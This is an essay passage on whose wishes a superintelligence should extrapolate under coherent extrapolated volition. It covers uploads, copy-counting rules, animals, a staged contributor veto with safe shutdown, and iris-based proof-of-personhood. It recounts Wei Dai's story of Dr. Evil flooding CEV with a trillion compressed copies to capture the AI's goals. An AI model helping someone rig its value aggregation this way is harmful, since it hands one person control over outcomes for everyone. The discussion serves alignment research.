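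Ruth's upload would face legal problems even without these laws. Most American states treat someone as dead once the entire brain has irreversibly stopped working, so after a destructive scan her heirs would inherit her house and officials would remove her from the voter rolls. A 2002 federal law defines words such as "person" and "human being" to include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. The definition doesn't exclude others, but an upload would need another basis for its claim. Victor is safer because none of these statutes deprives a living human being of personhood for having a machine in his head.

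Legal personhood would be a poor guide to whom a superintelligence should defer to. Corporations are legal persons and can own property and sue, but they don't vote in elections. A superintelligence that followed existing law would probably leave uploads out without anyone having considered whether it should.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai published a short story online, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, about what uploads could do to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In the story, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, to build the first machine intelligence. The institute's friendly AI is in final testing and will start to extrapolate humanity's volition in a week. Dr. Evil can scan and emulate brains, but his emulations run far too slowly to compete.

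Dr. Evil then notices that he may not need to catch up. CEV is supposed to weigh all humans equally, and he assumes that uploads count as human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, everyone else will have less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but identical files compress so well that a trillion identical copies would take up little more space than one. But the AI might treat identical copies as one individual, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies are still nearly identical, so the archive just fits in his storage. He then waits for the following week.

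The arithmetic is correct. With 8 billion other people, the total is 1.008 trillion, and everyone else together has about 0.8% of it. Only 792 billion copies would bring the others down to exactly 1%, and 8 billion would match them.

In theory, the storage is also sufficient. If he has room for 300 uploads, one complete copy leaves room for 299 to divide among a trillion small differences, or about three ten-billionths of an upload each. If an upload needed a petabyte (a million gigabytes), each difference could take up about 300 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. One brief experience might plausibly fit in that space.

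Dr. Evil's copies don't have to be running to count. Arbital's version of CEV includes people in cryonic storage whose minds are still recoverable, and a compressed upload is at least as recoverable as a frozen brain. A builder who adopted that clause out of kindness to frozen people would need a reason to treat Dr. Evil's archived copies differently.

The species test blocks the attack because no copy is an organism. The descent test also blocks it, as long as copying isn't a kind of birth. The personhood test is the most vulnerable of the three because it admits every copy that has a will. Requiring members to be awake would exclude people under anesthetic, and Dr. Evil could still meet the requirement by using more hardware to keep his copies running.

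A commenter on the story pointed out that this could happen without malice. A scientist who knew nothing about CEV might copy himself a trillion times to examine a trillion hypotheses, planning to merge the copies afterward. If the AI started before he merged them, he would dominate the result by accident. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that the extrapolation itself should determine how to combine people's wishes, and that programmers shouldn't impose an average. That might eventually produce a fairer rule, but the AI would still have to start by extrapolating the available minds, most of which would be Dr. Evil's.

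### Choosing the prototype

One commenter suggested extrapolating the volition of all humans who could exist, not just those who do. Then it wouldn't matter how many copies anyone made. Dai replied that the programmers would need a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds. They might describe a prototype of the human mind and count any mind within a certain distance of it as human. But the result would then depend on the prototype. If the programmers could choose it freely, they could make the volition of "humanity" come out however they wished, and might as well extrapolate only their own.

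Dr. Evil's copies can skew the average of all existing humans, though using that average seems more neutral. If the copies exist when the AI computes the average, they make up 99.2% of it, so the prototype is nearly identical to him and anyone who differs too much from him might not count as human.

This is a serious problem for any definition based on resemblance, including the view that a species is a cluster of traits, and it arises even without villains. Anna's mind would be far from any plausible prototype. Programmers could include her by increasing the permitted distance, but that would also admit many strange minds equally far away in other directions. Choosing the distance would give the programmers nearly as much power as choosing the prototype.

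An anonymous commenter then proposed drawing a boundary around existing minds instead of averaging them. This works better than averaging because a trillion near-copies would hardly move the boundary. But the boundary could still shrink if somebody killed everyone near the edge, and the AI would have to extrapolate an enormous number of people who never lived. Another commenter remarked that for every possible mind there is another that wants exactly the opposite. If both counted as human, their wishes would cancel out and leave the AI nothing to follow.

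### Four ways to count copies

Suppose builders do admit uploads. Ruth has a harmless scan and makes 99 copies, so there are 100 of her. The copies take different jobs, marry different people and read different books. Thirty years later there is a vote on whether to settle other planets. Of the 100, 60 are in favor and 40, including the original Ruth, are against. Four possible rules for counting their votes give four different results.

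| Rule | Votes in favor | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 60 | 40 |
| One vote per original person, cast by majority | 1 | 0 |
| One vote divided equally among the copies | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Votes only for those alive at a date before the copying | 0 | 1 |

Giving each copy a vote is most unfair to everyone else on the first day, when a rich enough person could buy an election by making copies of herself. The rule suits the 100 copies best after thirty years, when they are about as different as siblings and each has a life of her own to protect. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If the copies are at first the same person in several places, a single vote for all of them is correct at first, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

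Giving each original person one vote, shared among all their copies, keeps the total number of votes fixed. But if 100 copies split 60 to 40, the 40 lose their influence completely and are bound by the choice of 60 others who no longer know them well. Few people would accept making 100 cousins share one vote because they had the same great-grandmother.

A divided vote is more accurate, because each copy's opinion counts for something. But the shares keep shrinking: if every copy makes one more copy in each generation, a vote has split into 1,024 parts after ten generations. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among uploads, one participant would divide votes in the same way whenever anyone has a child, electronic or "flesh". This treats uploads and biological people alike, but most people would probably be outraged if two parents with four children had two votes among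 six people, a third each, while a childless couple kept a whole vote each.

A cut-off date is the simplest rule, and the hardest to cheat if it falls before anyone thinks of cheating. Under this rule, Ruth's copies never have a say, however long they live. If the scan destroyed the original Ruth, the builders have to choose one of the uploads to have a say, or none. The rule also needs an exception for ordinary children, or everyone born after the date would have no say either.

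Another commenter on Dai's story asked why any particular date would be fair. A count based on the population of 2000 favors groups that grew fastest from 1900 to 2000, while one based on 1900 favors groups that grew fastest before then. Gunnar Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil increased his numbers intentionally. Another participant pointed out that some groups are small because others massacred them, and that no moral theory adds the missing people back. Both points have some force. Intention is a good reason to discount Dr. Evil's copies, but it doesn't resolve the case of the scientist who copied himself for his work.

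Participants in *Ideas wanted* also considered making each copy wait to vote until it had diverged from the original. This would stop anyone from copying themselves just before an election and merging the copies just after. But copies could easily cheat on a test that required a certain amount of divergence by changing their taste in music and keeping their politics. Someone could even design copies not to diverge.

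A fixed waiting period is harder to fake, but it has to run in calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, and at a thousand times human speed, a copy would live through eighteen years in less than a week. Waiting alone also wouldn't stop someone patient, who could make a trillion copies, wait thirty years and then have a trillion voters.

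So the waiting period must be combined with a limit on copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps with permits or by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. They suggest that similar limits might be acceptable for digital minds, and that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

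These ideas could be combined. Copies could share one vote at first and receive full votes after thirty calendar years, and each person with a full vote could make one such copy every thirty years. The number of voters from one original would then double about every thirty years. That is rapid growth, but societies have experienced something similar, since world population grew at roughly that rate at its fastest in the 1960s. Dr. Evil would need about 1,200 years to reach a trillion votes, which would give his copies plenty of time to come to disagree with him.

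A limit like this would probably need strict enforcement, because anyone with a computer could make a copy in secret. One participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested transferring the maker's rights to any illegal copy. Another replied that someone might make 100 copies before the police arrived, and a hundredth of a person's property might be too little to live on. Withholding votes from the copies would also punish them for what their maker did. That seems unjust, but less so than letting the maker profit from breaking the rule.

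### Digital minds with very strong claims

Digital minds could overwhelm everyone else even without outnumbering them. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. Agar's post-persons would be super-patients. Super-beneficiaries are easier to imagine. They might run faster and so have centuries of experience in a year, feel more intense pleasure, or have wishes that are very easy to grant.

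Digital minds might also need much less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A government that distributed a basic income according to how much each recipient would benefit would then give almost all of it to digital minds. If it paid everyone equally instead, it could run out of money as digital minds multiplied. If digital minds had equal votes, they could also change the rules on property.

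Shulman and Bostrom don't think humans should simply insist on a privileged status. They mention Williams's loyalty to the species as a possible defense, but warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. Some digital minds may be so unlike humans that different treatment is reasonable, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reason doesn't apply to whole brain emulations, which would be very similar to human minds. Favoring one's own community doesn't exclude digital minds either, since people may be closer to an AI they work with every day than to a stranger on another continent.

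One proposed compromise would give super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The result would be nearly as good as possible from an impartial point of view. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because a world full of digital minds would be much richer than the present one.

This works for resources because people can divide them, but it doesn't work for votes. Humans with 0.01% of the votes could lose every decision, including the decision to keep the compromise. If a superintelligence deferred to humans and digital minds together, the humans' share would therefore need to be fixed before the digital minds outnumbered them, and protected from later votes.

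Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds who sincerely want to preserve such an arrangement. They leave open whether it would be wrong to engineer someone's preferences in such detail, and compare it to choosing a child's opinions through genetic engineering. Editing an upload is more like changing an adult's opinions. Ruth had opinions before the scan, so a clinic that edited them before starting the model would be overriding views she already held. If the superintelligence then followed the edited Ruth's preferences, it would be deferring to the clinic's choices rather than hers.

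## Combined tests and a starting list that members can amend

Anna passes the species and descent tests but probably fails the personhood test. Ruth's upload passes the personhood test, fails the species test, and may or may not pass the descent test. Builders who want to include both could combine the tests. Or they could begin with a starting list, which fixes the constituency on one date and lets its members decide on later changes.

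### Passing any test, or passing all of them

The loosest combination includes anyone who passes any of the three tests, and the strictest includes only those who pass all three. Builders could also require two out of three. "Disputed" in the table means the result depends on an open question, such as how to define a species or whether Ruth survives the scan.

| Candidate | Species | Descent | Personhood | Any one | Two of three | All three |
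|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who has no wishes about the future | Yes | Yes | No | In | In | Out |
| Ines, who has an extra pair of chromosomes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | In | In | Disputed |
| A woman whose first cell was manufactured | Disputed | No | Yes | In | Disputed | Out |
| Ruth's upload | No | Disputed | Yes | In | Disputed | Out |
| An AI system with plans and experiences | No | No | Yes | In | Out | Out |

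Including anyone who passes at least one of the three tests prevents most wrongful exclusions, but it also combines the loopholes of all three. The species test would bring in frozen embryos, which have no minds to model, and the personhood test would bring in Dr. Evil's trillion copies. Requiring all three tests stops Dr. Evil, but it excludes Anna and possibly every newborn baby.

Requiring two of the three tests gives sensible results in most of these cases, but species and descent nearly always go together, so the rule counts almost the same fact twice. An ordinary human passes without any particular mental capacity, while no AI system could pass, whatever it was like. Ruth's upload passes only if it inherits her descent, so the clinic would again have a reason to kill the original. It is hard to see any principle behind this rule other than matching the answers its designers wanted.

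### Mistakes that members can undo

A strict rule risks wrongful exclusion, and a loose one risks admitting members created to control the result. Wrongful exclusion looks easier to undo. If 8 billion members leave out a million uploads and regret it, they can admit the uploads the following year. If they let in 9 billion copies that a company designed to agree with it, a vote to expel the copies would need some of the copies' own votes. Under simple majority voting, 8 billion newcomers can block their own expulsion. If expulsion takes a two-thirds majority, slightly more than 4 billion can block it.

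This is a good argument for starting with a strict rule, but members can undo an exclusion only if they want to, and the excluded have no vote to pressure them with. Mississippi could have repealed its literacy test at any time but kept it until Congress intervened. Some exclusions also become permanent, for example if members delete the uploads before admitting them.

The danger of manufactured members depends mainly on how quickly someone can make them. Nobody can produce a billion people like Anna, so including the few million people with profound cognitive disability takes almost nothing away from other members. Ines and the woman with a manufactured genome each needed a pregnancy (or a machine that replaced one) and a childhood. Builders could therefore include anyone who passes a single test if such beings are slow to make, and delay including uploads and AI systems until there is an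 enforceable limit on creating them. The reason for the delay would be practical, and wouldn't imply that an upload's wishes matter less.

### Protection for many and a vote for fewer

A superintelligence could also avoid choosing one test by using different tests for different purposes. The law protects small children and foreign residents from assault, although they can't vote in national elections. A superintelligence could similarly protect every being that may have experiences, but follow the choices only of those with a will about the wider future. Anna and a pig would then have protection but no vote, while Ruth's upload might have both.

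The burden on members depends on the kind of protection. If the AI has to weigh everyone's interests equally, a trillion digital minds could take most of the world's resources even without a vote. A ban on torture takes nothing more from members as the number of protected minds grows. Duties to provide food or computing power do grow with that number, so it would be sensible to impose them on whoever creates the minds.

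Someone also has to write the protections. If members can repeal the protections, Anna and the pig still rely on goodwill, but if nobody can, the builders have to get them right the first time. Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI for this reason, and guesses that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. If each right independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, even a list of three would be free of mistakes only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). He expects humanity's extrapolated volition to add such rights itself, and predicts that the majority will then complain that those rights should never have been subject to a vote.

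His caution seems excessive for the simplest protections. A permanent ban on torturing beings who can feel might turn out to be badly worded, but it is hard to imagine a wiser humanity regretting it. Permanent rules about property or reproduction would be much riskier.

### Letting the first members decide

Yudkowsky's initial members would be the billions of people alive at the start, and the majority of their extrapolated volitions would choose "whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees". This would happen when the AI rewrites its own rules to match what it has found humanity to want.

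He argues for this mostly from the risk of moral mistakes. He lists ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He also imagines that many Americans of 1800, even some opponents of slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he doesn't think their horror should have been binding. Programmers are in the same position toward the future, so he doesn't want them to settle the matter either.

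He therefore wants the first version of the AI to avoid irreversible steps. For example, he rejects an AI that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish. A collective process could later decide to leave everyone to their own wishes, but separate individual processes could not rebuild a collective one. Admitting members can also be irreversible, but a few hundred thousand chimpanzees could not block much.

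Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this makes the programmers neutral. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and allows that different starting points might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standards. If so, a list that its members can amend may never lose the bias of its first members, because they would judge every amendment by their own extrapolated values.

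Members can also amend the list by removing people. Yudkowsky supposes that only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since the rule wouldn't hurt anyone voting for it. They might also rewrite the AI to include only themselves. Further exclusions could follow, and if each new majority expelled a fifth of the remaining members, ten rounds would reduce 8 billion people to about 860 million.

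He calls this "a real possibility" but doesn't try to rule it out in advance, because an extra rule adds complexity and might block something that made more sense than the programmers realized. He would let the programmers stop the project but not steer it. They could shut it down before the final start, or appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

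It seems worth adding a rule that nobody on the starting list can lose their place. Yudkowsky dislikes one-way steps like this, but nobody could exploit the rule by manufacturing members, since the starting list is already closed. The rule would protect Anna's membership but do nothing for beings who were never on the list.

### Moret's objection to goodwill

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that these outsiders shouldn't have to depend on the members' goodwill. He imagines a superintelligence that extrapolates only the values of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own. Few people would accept the plan on that basis, because there is a real chance that men wouldn't, and women would then be harmed. Moret thinks the same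 reasoning applies to a plan that extrapolates only human values.

His main evidence is factory farming. People cause animals immense suffering for the small benefit of taste, and if men had treated women that badly, extrapolating only men would look even more dangerous. He thinks digital minds and wild animals are especially exposed to suffering on a huge scale. Digital minds are easy to copy, animals suffering on a distant planet would stay there without guards, and people may not realize that a strange kind of mind is suffering. He worries that humans will spread wildlife through space or run vast numbers of simulations without meaning any harm.

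Moret proposes that the AI follow what all sentient beings would agree on if they had much longer to think in better conditions. Sentient beings are those that can have good or bad experiences, and he would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He argues that the builders must decide whom to include, because the AI can't work out what anyone would want until they have specified whose wishes to start from.

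Moret has an answer to each of Arbital's three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Uncertainty about whether mammals matter is a reason to include them, because a chance of harming a being is worse than no chance.
- Predators might have violent wishes, but their victims would be included too, and hardly any wish is stronger than the wish to escape extreme suffering.
- Fairness doesn't favor humans, since infants and uncontacted tribes have no more power over the project than animals do, and Arbital includes them. All of these beings will be affected, which in many theories of democracy gives them a claim to representation.

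He also argues against the view that the list can safely stay narrow. If it matters that animals are left out, this must be because including them would change what the AI does. In that case, their interests probably won't receive equal consideration if they are left out.

This argument shows that membership matters, but not that every being whose interests count must also have a vote. Entomologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human. If each ant counted as much as a human, human wishes would hardly affect the result. Even if we discounted ants to reflect a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are sentient, they would still have 2,500 times the weight of humanity. Moret could reply that an extrapolated ant would be wise and cooperative, but an ant has even less of a view about the next century than Anna does, so the AI would have to invent nearly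 all of it.

Moret's argument is strongest in cases of severe suffering, where no such invention is necessary. A pig in pain wants the pain to stop, and permanent protection against cruelty would respect that wish without extrapolating the pig's views on anything else. His objection to goodwill is therefore a strong argument for a wide first tier but a weaker one for a wide constituency.

He considers the risk that an AI trying to satisfy whoever exists after it acts could create huge numbers of minds with wishes that are trivially easy to grant. His version acts for the beings who exist at the time and counts new ones only once they exist. He expects existing members to see the danger and refuse to create such minds. That is plausible if they are united, but a majority faction could approve a few billion minds who shared its opinions, and those minds would then have to be counted.

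Moret thinks builders have very strong reasons to adopt his proposal, but he doesn't conclude that they should, because other considerations might outweigh those reasons. An attempt that nearly succeeded could be worse than a cruder plan, for example if the AI created many digital minds because it valued them but misjudged what hurt them. A fault that reversed the AI's goal would make it work against the wishes of every sentient being. Pushing for the proposal might also provoke opponents and leave animals worse off.

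### A check on a callous majority

In Arbital's example of the 90% who would mistreat artificial people, the people who built the AI belong to the other 10%. Taking control themselves would defeat the purpose of the project, so the page suggests a check in stages:

1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth.
2. Separately, it extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. This group can accept or reject the first result but can't edit it.
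3. If the group rejects it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever parts would act alone and without concern for others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote yes or no on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI also deletes some thoughts from the models. People in the first extrapolation don't worry about the check, so that the threat of a veto can't change what they want. Contributors don't consider whether the next stage would suit them better, so they should reject a result only if they find it too horrible to allow.

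Leaving out the ruthless is meant as a kind of poetic justice, since someone who would ignore everyone else if he were in charge can't consistently complain when others ignore him. The check also gives contributors little room to steer, because it has only three possible outcomes. Their choice amounts to about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Yudkowsky suggested the same limit in 2004, when he said that programmers might reasonably try up to three definitions of what humanity wants.

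The third stage of the check has a gap because its result depends on who counts as "others". The 90% in the example may be considerate toward one another and callous only toward artificial people. If "others" means other humans, they all pass, and the second result could be as bad as the first. If it means every sentient being, the builders have already taken Moret's side on whose welfare matters. Taken literally, the filter might also remove Anna, who would show no concern for distant strangers if she had unlimited power, because she doesn't know they exist.

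The contributors may also be callous, and the check does not help a group that both they and the majority disregard. Weighting by contribution would give the project's largest funders the most influence.

Arbital considers whether the same method could begin one step wider, with a volition that includes animals, and fall back to humans only if the contributors rejected it. It again answers that mammals don't sponsor the project and won't resent being left out. This may be a good answer as far as avoiding conflict goes, but it drops the objection that animals might have appalling wishes, since the check could catch those just as it is meant to catch appalling human ones.

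### What proof-of-personhood systems verify

Any starting list would need a way to confirm that each person on it is real and appears only once. Companies already sell something similar. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, a device called the Orb photographs someone's eyes and face to confirm that they are human, then computes a code from their irises to check that they have never enrolled before. WorldDAO's *Proof of Personhood (PoP)*, a copy of the project's white paper, lists "the democratic governance of AI" as a possible use.

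*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes proof of personhood as verifying that an individual is human and unique while preserving their anonymity. "Personhood" in this field has little to do with Locke's use of the word. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Personhood credentials* (2024), explains how a holder could enroll once and then prove to a website that they have a valid credential and haven't already used it there, without revealing who they are. An election could use this to allow each holder one anonymous ballot. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) mentions palms and fingerprints as ways to tell people from machines.

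All of these methods check for a unique living human body. According to a commentary from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, the Orb ends up "codifying the definition of the human". If so, the definition is roughly the species test, with one place per body. An iris scan works better than a DNA test here because identical twins have different irises.

Enrollment is far too low for such a system to serve as a list of humanity. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reported in April 2026 that 18 million people had scanned their irises, about one person in 440. It also listed bans or enforcement action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and other places. Two months later, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gave a figure of 450 million sign-ups,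 which is hard to reconcile with the earlier number and would still be under 6% of humanity.

None of the published descriptions discusses the hard cases, but the method suggests some answers. Anna seems to qualify, because she has human eyes and nobody would examine her reasoning. She might still be turned away in practice, because she can't consent to the scan and may not look into the device when asked. If a helper kept her credential on a phone, the helper would effectively control her vote.

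Ines would have no difficulty, since the Orb doesn't count chromosomes. Someone who had replaced their eyes with better ones might be rejected as not human. Or, if the new irises looked natural, the system could mistake that person for someone new and issue a second credential.

Victor would pass at every stage, even when machines do all his thinking, because the Orb checks his eyes and not where his choices come from. An AI system joined to a willing human would also pass.

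AI systems can't enroll in their own right. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes a service that lets banks identify an AI agent by proofs from the user who delegated a task to it, so the agent always acts for a human. Ruth's upload has no eyes to scan, so it couldn't enroll, and neither could Dr. Evil's copies. If Ruth had enrolled before her operation, the upload might use her old credential for a while, since people visit an Orb only once, but it would fail wherever a service asked for a fresh check through a phone camera. It could then take part only as Ruth's AI agent, and if the brain scan that created it killed her, she couldn't delegate anything to it.
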